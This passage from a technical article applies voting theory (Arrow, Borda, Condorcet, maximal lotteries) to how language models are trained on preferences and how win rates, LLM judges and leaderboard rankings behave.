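The objection is particularly relevant to language models, because the list of responses often depends on what a model happened to generate. It is weaker if μ is fixed in advance, because each response's score then depends only on its own results against μ, and adding another candidate doesn't change the existing scores. The ranking of red and blue still depends on how often μ draws green, so whoever chooses μ has to justify it.

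No ranking method can fully meet Maura-Rivero and colleagues' standard. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking while satisfying independence, respecting unanimous preferences and avoiding a dictator. Majority rule satisfies independence, but it can produce cycles instead of a ranking.

### Should margins count?

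Maskin (2025), *Borda’s Rule and Arrow’s Independence Condition*, argues that Arrow's independence condition is too strict because it prevents a group's ranking from reflecting how strongly people feel. An earlier version, Maskin (2022), *Arrow’s Theorem, May’s Axioms, and Borda’s Rule*, illustrates this with two elections. In the first, 45% of voters rank the candidates x, z, y and 55% rank them y, x, z. With 3, 2 and 1 points for first, second and third place, x beats y by 245 to 210 per 100 voters. In the second, the 45% rank them x, y, z instead, and y beats x by 255 to 245.

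No voter has changed sides between x and y, but Maskin argues that the first group's votes contain different information in the two elections. When these voters put z between x and y, they probably see a larger difference between x and y than when they rank the two next to each other.

He makes this precise for an observer who treats each voter's utilities as independent draws from one distribution. The expected difference in utility between two candidates is then larger when the voter ranks a third between them. If the distribution is uniform from 0 to 1, a voter's first, second and third choices have expected utilities of 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. These are equally spaced, so ranking candidates by Borda points gives the same order as ranking them by expected total utility.

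Maskin therefore proposes a modified independence condition. The group's ranking of x and y may depend on how each person ranks the two and on how many candidates each person places between them, but on nothing else. He proves that the Borda count is the only rule that satisfies this condition together with five others:

- The rule works for every possible set of rankings.
- It treats all voters equally.
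- It treats all candidates equally.
- If x rises relative to y in some voters' rankings, x can't fall relative to y in the group's ranking, and a tie between them breaks in favour of x. The change from one order to the other must also pass through a tie.
- If several separate groups all produce the same ranking without ties, the candidate at the top of that ranking also comes top when the groups vote together.

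The central step of the proof determines the winner in the colour example. Suppose a third of people hold each of the rankings red, green, blue; green, blue, red; and blue, red, green. The three colours must tie by symmetry. Now let everyone with the second ranking switch to the third. Blue is directly above red in both, so modified independence requires blue and red to stay tied. Two-thirds of people now rank blue, red, green, and one-third rank red, green, blue. If fewer than two-thirds rank blue first, red must rank higher. In Maura-Rivero and colleagues' example the share is 60%, so a rule that satisfies Maskin's conditions has to choose red.

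Maskin assumes a continuum of voters. *Borda rule and Arrow's independence condition in finite societies* (Barokas and Nitzan, 2025) extends the theorem to finitely many voters by adding the condition that a small change in voters' preferences shouldn't affect the result too much. According to Maskin, Gabriel Gendler found a rule other than Borda's that satisfies every condition except the last in the list. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) shows that with four or more candidates, fewer conditions are enough to single out the Borda count.

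The theorem supports the ordinary Borda count more directly than the generalized score, because treating all candidates equally rules out weighting some opponents more than others. A developer who uses an uneven μ therefore needs a separate reason for the weights, such as how often each opponent will occur in practice.

Weakening Arrow's condition can also lead to methods other than Borda. In *Axioms for Defeat in Democratic Elections*, Holliday and Pacuit (2020) combine a different weakening with five other conditions and derive a method called Split Cycle. It discards the smallest majority in each cycle and keeps the others, so a Condorcet winner always wins. Both theorems are correct, but their conditions allow different information from the other candidates to affect a comparison.

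The case for counting margins depends on whether a candidate's position between two others indicates strength of feeling. If each of the ten judges values a first place at 1, a second at 0.5 and a last place at 0, B has the highest average utility, 0.65 against 0.60 for A. But in an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues with the same preference probabilities, A's supporters valued it so highly that A was by far the best. Pairwise comparisons alone can't distinguish these cases.

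Supporters and critics of Borda often describe the same tendency in different words. Halpern and colleagues say that the Borda count favours broadly acceptable responses over those with a narrower majority behind them. B is broadly acceptable in this sense, since only one of the ten judges ranks it last, while four rank A last. Critics say that Borda favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

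### Black's compromise

As a compromise, the economist Duncan Black proposed in 1958 to choose the Condorcet winner if there is one and, if there isn't, as can happen with a cycle, the candidate with the most Borda points. For the ten judges, this rule selects A. Barberà and Bossert give what they believe is the first set of conditions that characterises it. They quote Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick, who had earlier criticised it as "somewhat ad hoc" because Black hadn't derived it from desirable properties.

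Black's rule also violates the last of Maskin's conditions, because two groups can choose the same response by different methods and then choose another when combined. Suppose 14 more judges join the original ten. Six of them rank the responses B, A, C, five rank them A, C, B, and three rank them C, B, A. Their majorities form a cycle, so Black's rule uses the Borda count, which gives A 16 points, B 15 and C 11. Both groups therefore choose A. But among all 24 judges, B beats A by 13 to 11 and C by 15 to 9, so B is the Condorcet winner and the combined group chooses B.

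Developers also can't apply Black's rule to a fitted reward or a list of Borda scores, because neither shows which response wins each direct comparison. They would have to estimate the preference probabilities separately. With many responses, finding a Condorcet winner may require far more comparisons than estimating each response's average win rate.

### Which rule gives people more of what they value?

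One can also judge a rule by the average utility of its choices. Gölz and colleagues compare the Borda count with a maximal lottery, which is a distribution over responses that wins at least half the time against every other distribution. If there is a Condorcet winner, a maximal lottery always returns it. In the cycle where each of three responses beats the next with probability 0.7, it returns each response a third of the time. Maura-Rivero and colleagues recommend maximal lotteries for language models for these reasons.

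The comparison assumes that each judge gives every response a utility between 0 and 1 and prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). Utilities can differ between judges, but all judges share the same β, which measures how reliably they choose the better response. Both responses in each comparison are drawn independently from μ, and the number of comparisons grows without limit. As before, a rule's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best average utility to the average utility the rule achieves.

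Some distortion is unavoidable. Let β be 5, and suppose about 20% of judges give one special response a utility of 1 and all others 0. The other 80% give the special response 0 and all others 0.1. The minority almost always chooses the special response, while the rest reject it only 62% of the time, so every comparison comes out almost exactly even. The data don't reveal which response is special, but its average utility is 2.5 times that of the others. With more extreme versions of this example, Gölz and colleagues prove that if each judge makes one comparison and there are many responses, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

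D = (β/2)(1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

A maximal lottery achieves exactly this. The proof takes the average utilities U of two responses and uses the bound

P(x≻y) − 1/2 ≤ β[U(x)/4 − ℓU(y)], where ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β.

A maximal lottery wins at least half the time against the response with the highest average utility. The left-hand side is therefore at least zero on average, so the best response has at most D = 1/(4ℓ) times the lottery's average utility. A Borda winner may lose to the best response more than half the time, since it is guaranteed only to score at least as high against μ. Gölz and colleagues therefore apply the bound twice to compare the Borda winner with the best response, and obtain a distortion of at most D².

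The Borda bound from *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, described earlier, is 2D. The paper assumes that all opponents have equal weight and that each judge ranks every response, building the ranking from the top by repeatedly choosing among the remaining responses with probabilities proportional to e^(βu).

| β | Maximal lottery, D | Borda, 2025 bound, D² | Borda, 2026 bound, 2D |
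|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.72 | 2.63 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 6.42 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 25.00 | 10.00 |

The newer bound is better only when β is above about 3.8. It can't be tightened much for large β, since Gölz and colleagues construct cases in which Borda's distortion is close to β. In the worst case, then, the Borda winner has about half the utility that a maximal lottery guarantees.

Overruling majorities doesn't cause this gap. Copeland's rule always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one, yet *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* gives it the same upper bound of 2D and a worst case close to β. The paper also proves that any rule that picks a single winner from pairwise margins rounded to a fixed precision has a distortion of at least about 5β/8 when β is large. A maximal lottery can reach about β/2 because it can choose at random.

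Borda's disadvantage can be much greater when training has to keep the policy close to a reference policy. Suppose β is 10 and all but two in every 10,000 judges value X at 0.1, Y at 0 and Z at 1. Those two value Y at 1 and X and Z at 0. X has about 500 times the average utility of Y, and 73% of judges would choose X over Y. But Y beats Z slightly more often than X does, 2.5 times in 10,000 compared with 2.2. If Z makes up more than 99.99% of the opponents, Y has a higher score than X.

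This would be harmless if the developer could return Z, the best of the three. But if the reference policy almost never returns Z, a limit on drift can prevent the new policy from returning it often. The developer then has to choose mainly between X and Y, and Y has the higher reward. Gölz and colleagues use such cases to prove that the distortion of reward-based training can grow exponentially with β, while a maximal lottery under the same limit keeps its guarantee of D.

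The example depends on an extreme difference between the comparison data and the reference policy. Developers often draw the compared responses from the reference policy itself, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can become in that case.

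## What do reported win rates of language models measure?

A reported win rate is a generalized Borda score averaged over the test prompts, so it depends on the opponents and the judge as well as the model. Some benchmarks use one stored answer per prompt as the opponent, and others use a pool of models. Changing the opponent can change the ranking even when the judge's preferences contain no cycle, and researchers have observed this with language models as judges.

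### One stored answer per prompt

AlpacaEval, with 805 instructions, and Arena-Hard-v2.0, with 750 prompts, both use a fixed baseline. The developers store one answer to each prompt from a baseline model. A second language model, the judge, compares each tested model's answer with the stored one. For each prompt x, μ therefore puts all its weight on a single answer z_x. If the tested model answers y_x, the reported figure over N prompts is

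(1/N) Σ_x P(y_x≻z_x | x),

an average of head-to-head probabilities. The preferences now come from a language model instead of a population of people, which changes P but not the identity.

The identity requires P(y≻z) + P(z≻y) = 1. A judge that tends to favour the answer it sees first breaks this rule, so evaluators often ask for both orders and average the results. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) did this with AlpacaEval, taking P from the judge's probabilities of naming each answer. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) had judges choose one of five verdicts on Arena-Hard, from a clear loss to a clear win, and converted these to 0, 1/2 or 1. AlpacaEval also has a length-controlled version, in which a statistical model first adjusts the preferences for answer length.

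With a stored baseline, the ranking is a single column of the preference matrix. Suppose A, B and C are three models' answers to one prompt, and the ten judges evaluate them:

| Stored answer | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | A, then B and C tied |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | A, B, C |
| C | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | B, A, C |

A stored answer is also only one draw from the baseline model. If that model returns B and C equally often, response B has a win rate of 0.7 against the model, but 0.5 if the stored answer is B and 0.9 if it is C. This sampling error largely averages out over hundreds of prompts. The remaining error affects every tested model, because all of them are compared with the same stored answers.

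### Averages and ratings on a leaderboard

If every model in a pool is compared with every other on the same prompts, each model's average win rate is a Borda score over the pool's outputs. The models are the candidates, and the prompts act partly as voters. So a judge who ranks the answers consistently on every prompt can still produce a cycle among the models, just as consistent voters can produce one among candidates.

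Many leaderboards publish a fitted Bradley–Terry rating instead of an average win rate. When all pairs meet equally often and a finite best fit exists, the two must rank the models in the same order, by the theorem on fitted rewards. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, ran such a tournament with eight summarisation systems and four language-model judges, and compared several ranking methods with a human ranking of the summaries' coherence. Under each judge, the average win rate and the Bradley–Terry rating disagreed with the human ranking on the same number of the 28 pairs of systems (6, 5, 13 and 4 for the four judges).

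With a single baseline, average win rate and Bradley–Terry rank the tested models in the same order but can disagree about where the baseline ranks. Each tested model's Bradley–Terry rating is the log-odds of its win rate against the baseline, which preserves the order. The baseline, however, faces different opponents from the other models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues score it by its average win rate against them. If B is the baseline in the ten-judge example, A scores 0.6 and C scores 0.1, so B's average is 1 − (0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 0.65, the highest of the three. But A's Bradley–Terry rating is 0.41 higher than B's, because A beats B.

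Chatbot Arena is the best-known leaderboard without a balanced schedule. Its users submit prompts, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one, and the site fits Bradley–Terry ratings to the votes. Gölz and colleagues point out that the site deliberately samples new and highly ranked models more often. In the long run, this uneven sampling affects the ratings only if the Bradley–Terry model is false. The ratings may then rank the models differently from their average win rates, and Gölz and colleagues show that the top-rated model can have far lower average utility than another listed model.

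There is good evidence that the model is false for the Arena, but the error mostly affects the odds between related models. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million votes on 129 models. They fitted

log-odds of i beating j = k(sᵢ − sⱼ),

where s is a model's score and k is 1 for unrelated models. With ties dropped, k was 1.37 for two versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. Llama 3 70B, for example, won 64.7% of its decisive votes against Llama 3 8B, whereas the two models' results against shared opponents implied 60.3%. Like the child's two bicycles, near-copies are easier to tell apart than their overall scores suggest.

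The order on the leaderboard barely changed when Bakshi and colleagues corrected for this. The size of the effect also depends on how one counts ties, which are more common between related models. Counting ties as half-wins, as the Borda score does, reduces the three multipliers to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. A lab that wants to know how often its new model beats the old one should still look at direct comparisons between the two, because the gap in ratings is likely to understate the new model's win rate.

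### How consistent are language-model judges?

Researchers usually measure a judge's inconsistency by counting cycles among three answers to the same prompt. The rates vary widely:

| Study | Judge | Share of triples that are inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% |
| Gupta and Kumar (coherence) | Four models | 0.8–4.1% |

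For long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5.

A judge that flipped a coin for every pair would produce cycles in 25% of triples, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than chance. Xu and colleagues found that the order of presentation affected at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three comparisons on over 96% of the instructions. GPT-4-Turbo was much more consistent, and its highest rate of cycles came from comparing three models of similar quality.

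Cycles can look rare or common depending on whether they are counted per triple or per document. Gupta and Kumar stress that although under 5% of triples were cyclic, between a third and a half of the documents had at least one cycle. But eight systems form 56 triples per document. At 0.8% per triple, the rate for their most consistent judge, cycles scattered at random would appear in about 36% of documents, close to the actual 33%. For the least consistent judge, random scattering would put a cycle in about 90% of documents, but only 50% had one, so that judge's cycles were concentrated in a few difficult cases.

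Ties add another kind of inconsistency. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) had the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders and recorded a tie when the two verdicts disagreed. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, 15.2% of the small groups of answers they tested contained a contradiction. Most of these involved ties, as when the judge calls x equal to y and y equal to z but prefers x to z. Their method, which uses the judge's probabilities in both orders to settle doubtful cases, cut the rate to 4.4%. Much of the inconsistency therefore came from rounding probabilities to wins, draws and losses. The Borda score avoids this rounding when it uses the probabilities directly.

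Stronger judges still have this problem, at least when the answers are close. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, collected six answers to each of 650 questions and had judges compare all 15 pairs in both orders. When all six answers came from the same model, even GPT-5 and Gemini-2.5-Pro had inconsistent preferences in nearly a quarter of cases. People did no better on the difficult questions, giving inconsistent verdicts on about a third of pairs.

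A cycle in single verdicts doesn't prove a cycle in the underlying probabilities. Single labels from the ten judges, for example, sometimes form a cycle when their majority verdicts don't. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) addressed this problem in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* by asking the same question many times. They gave seven open-weight models every pair from lists of 50 items, such as jokes or cities, in four wordings and both orders. They then tested whether one underlying order plus random noise could explain the violations of strong stochastic transitivity. For nearly all combinations of model and task, it could not, and the violations remained when they held the wording and order fixed.

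Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model's choices mix several consistent orderings, much as an electorate's do. Most of their tasks differ from grading a chatbot's answers, so the evidence about benchmarks is indirect. It still suggests that sampling a judge more often won't make its preferences fit a single reward.

### How far do rankings move?

Xu and colleagues compared 20 models with one another on AlpacaEval, then ranked them 20 times, using each model once as the baseline. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences, averaged over all instructions, contained no cycle among the models. Even so, only 20% of the models kept the same rank in all 20 rankings. On average, 61% of the models held the same position in any two rankings.

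These changes in rank require strong stochastic transitivity to fail, but they don't require cycles. Under strong stochastic transitivity, two models that tie should do equally well against a third. GPT-4-Turbo, as a contestant, tied with GPT-4o at 0.50, but it beat Claude 3 Opus with probability 0.72, compared with 0.68 for GPT-4o. This gap is small, and many of the changes in rank probably involve models that are nearly equal.

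Replacing the fixed baseline with the full tournament brought the ranking a little closer to Chatbot Arena's. With length control, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) rose from 0.821 to 0.863, so four more of the 190 pairs of models were in the same order as on the Arena. Xu and colleagues fitted Bradley–Terry ratings to the tournament, but the improvement came from the broader set of opponents. They compared every pair of models on the same instructions, so averaging the same preferences would have given the same ranking.

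Don-Yehiya and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale, with 22 newer models, five judges and about 866,000 comparisons. With DeepSeek-v3 as the judge, the best baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-strength model. The ranking it produced reversed only 5 of the 231 pairs in the full tournament's ranking. Very weak baselines did badly, but the worst was o3, the strongest model in the pool, with 21 reversed pairs.

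Comparing two models against an opponent that nearly always wins, or nearly always loses, shows little about the difference between them. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. More prompts reduce the resulting random error, and the average baseline's agreement with human rankings matched the full tournament's at around 600 prompts. Agreement with o3 as the baseline stayed well below the full tournament's, which suggests that part of its disagreement with human rankings comes from a real difference between two Borda scores.

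The choice of judge affects the correlation with human rankings about as much as the choice of baseline. Across Don-Yehiya and colleagues' five judges, the full tournament's correlation ranged from 0.33 to 0.51. For any one judge, changing the baseline shifted the correlation by 0.18 to 0.31. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found a wider spread among newer judges. On 2,156 English comparisons, it reported a rank correlation of 0.94 with Claude Haiku 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the judge, 0.61 with Claude Opus 5.5 on a low-effort setting, and 0.11 with GPT-6 Luna with reasoning turned off. A more capable model isn't necessarily a better judge, although the different settings make it hard to compare the models.

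### How many comparisons does an estimate need?

One random judge's label comparing y with one opponent drawn from μ is an unbiased estimate of B_μ(y). Its variance is B_μ(y)(1 − B_μ(y)), which is at most 1/4.

For the ten judges and a uniform μ, B scores 0.600 and A scores 0.567. The variances of a single label are 0.240 and 0.246. With n independent labels for each response, the standard error of the difference is √(0.486/n), so the gap of 0.033 is two standard errors when n is about 1,750. Detecting the gap with 80% probability in an ordinary 5% test takes about 3,400 labels for each response. Direct votes between A and B reverse the ranking, and about 100 of them are enough to put A's 60–40 majority two standard errors from a tie.

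It helps to draw a new opponent for every label. The variance of a label has two parts:

B_μ(y)(1 − B_μ(y)) = E_z[P(y≻z)(1 − P(y≻z))] + Var_z[P(y≻z)].

The first part of the variance comes from the judges and the second from the choice of opponent. For response B, they are 0.193 and 0.047. If researchers collect ten labels for each opponent they draw, the second part counts ten times as much, and they need 2.75 times as many labels to reach the same precision as with a new opponent for each label. If the list of opponents is short, they can remove the second part by using each opponent in exact proportion to its probability in the sampling distribution.

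Benchmarks need fewer comparisons when they test all models on the same prompts against the same stored answers. Only prompts on which two models get different verdicts then help to rank them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that if the better model does better on 55% of those prompts, a one-sided 5% test needs 617 of them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With o3 as the baseline, only 45% of prompts separate a typical pair of models, so the benchmark would need about 1,370 prompts, more than the 750 in Arena-Hard.

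Researchers can also estimate scores from data in which both responses come from μ. Lombardo, Boiardi and colleagues (2020) do this in *Top-Rank-Focused Adaptive Vote Collection for the Evaluation of Domain-Specific Semantic Models*, scoring each item by its share of wins and counting ties as half-wins. To concentrate votes on the best items, they hold several ballots and keep only the top items after each one. The remaining items then face stronger opponents and win less often, so each ballot gives Borda scores for a different μ. Lombardo and colleagues therefore rescale the later scores before averaging them with the earlier ones.

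Gölz and colleagues give a bound for the case in which n judges each make d comparisons among m responses, with both responses drawn from μ. Let μ_min be the probability of the rarest response. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in every response's score is at most a constant times

√(log(m/δ) / (n · min{1, d μ_min²})) + m log(m/δ) / (n μ_min),

provided that δ is at least 2m · exp(−n d μ_min/8). The first term falls like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many judges. Asking each judge for more comparisons helps only until d reaches 1/μ_min². After that, the limit is the number of people, because one person's answers may all reflect the same opinions.

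The scores of rarely drawn responses are hard to estimate because those responses hardly appear in the data. The expected number of appearances of y is 2ndμ(y). In 10,000 comparisons, a response with probability 0.1 appears about 2,000 times, and its score has a standard error of about 0.01. A response with probability 0.001 appears only about 20 times, which raises the standard error to about 0.11, so it could easily rank first in a long list by chance.

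The bound overstates the error when each judge makes one comparison. μ_min is squared because the proof bounds the error for every pair separately, and two rare responses are almost never compared with each other. Directly counting each response's appearances gives an error of order 1/√(nμ_min), apart from the logarithm. If researchers choose y themselves and draw only the opponent from μ, the error doesn't depend on μ(y).

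### Training a model to win

If success is measured by win rate, developers could train a model to maximise it directly. Zhang and Ranganath tested this on two datasets. For each one, they trained a judge model, relabelled the data with it, and used the same judge for the final evaluation, so they knew the true preferences. They could therefore estimate the win rate that the ideal solution of each training objective would reach against the starting model, and compare it with the win rate that training achieved.

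Reward-based training fell well short of its ideal. A learned reward that misrepresented the judge might have explained this, but replacing it with the judge's exact preferences made the result worse. Direct optimisation of the win rate had similar trouble. With the exact preferences on a dataset about helpful and harmless conversation, the results for different penalties on drift were:

| Penalty weight | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
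|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the starting model | 45.1% | 68.4% | 66.4% | 65.3% |

In theory, a weaker penalty leaves more room to improve, so the win rate should rise from left to right. The first figure is below 50%, which an unchanged model would have reached. The win rate was only 35.0% with the logarithm of the preference probability as the objective and the weakest penalty.

Zhang and Ranganath attribute the gap to the difficulty of optimisation. Training relied on noisy estimates based on one response from the current model and one from the starting model for each prompt. They recommend training several times from different random starts.

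A simpler method came closer to its theoretical result, although that result is modest. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model to imitate the preferred response in each pair. If both responses come from μ, the ideal policy returns y with probability 2μ(y)B_μ(y), where the 2 appears because the average score is 1/2. Its win rate against μ is therefore

2 Σ_y μ(y) B_μ(y)² = 1/2 + 2 Var_μ(B_μ).

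The improvement depends on how much the scores vary among the model's own responses. For the ten judges and a uniform μ, the formula gives 0.528, while always returning B gives 0.600. In the experiments, supervised fine-tuning performed about as well as its formula predicted.

DPO did so only when the penalty was strong. Its loss can also improve while the win rate falls, for instance when the model ranks the recorded responses more accurately but starts to produce bad responses that aren't in the data. Zhang and Ranganath therefore advise developers who use DPO to save several versions of the model during training and choose the one with the highest measured win rate.
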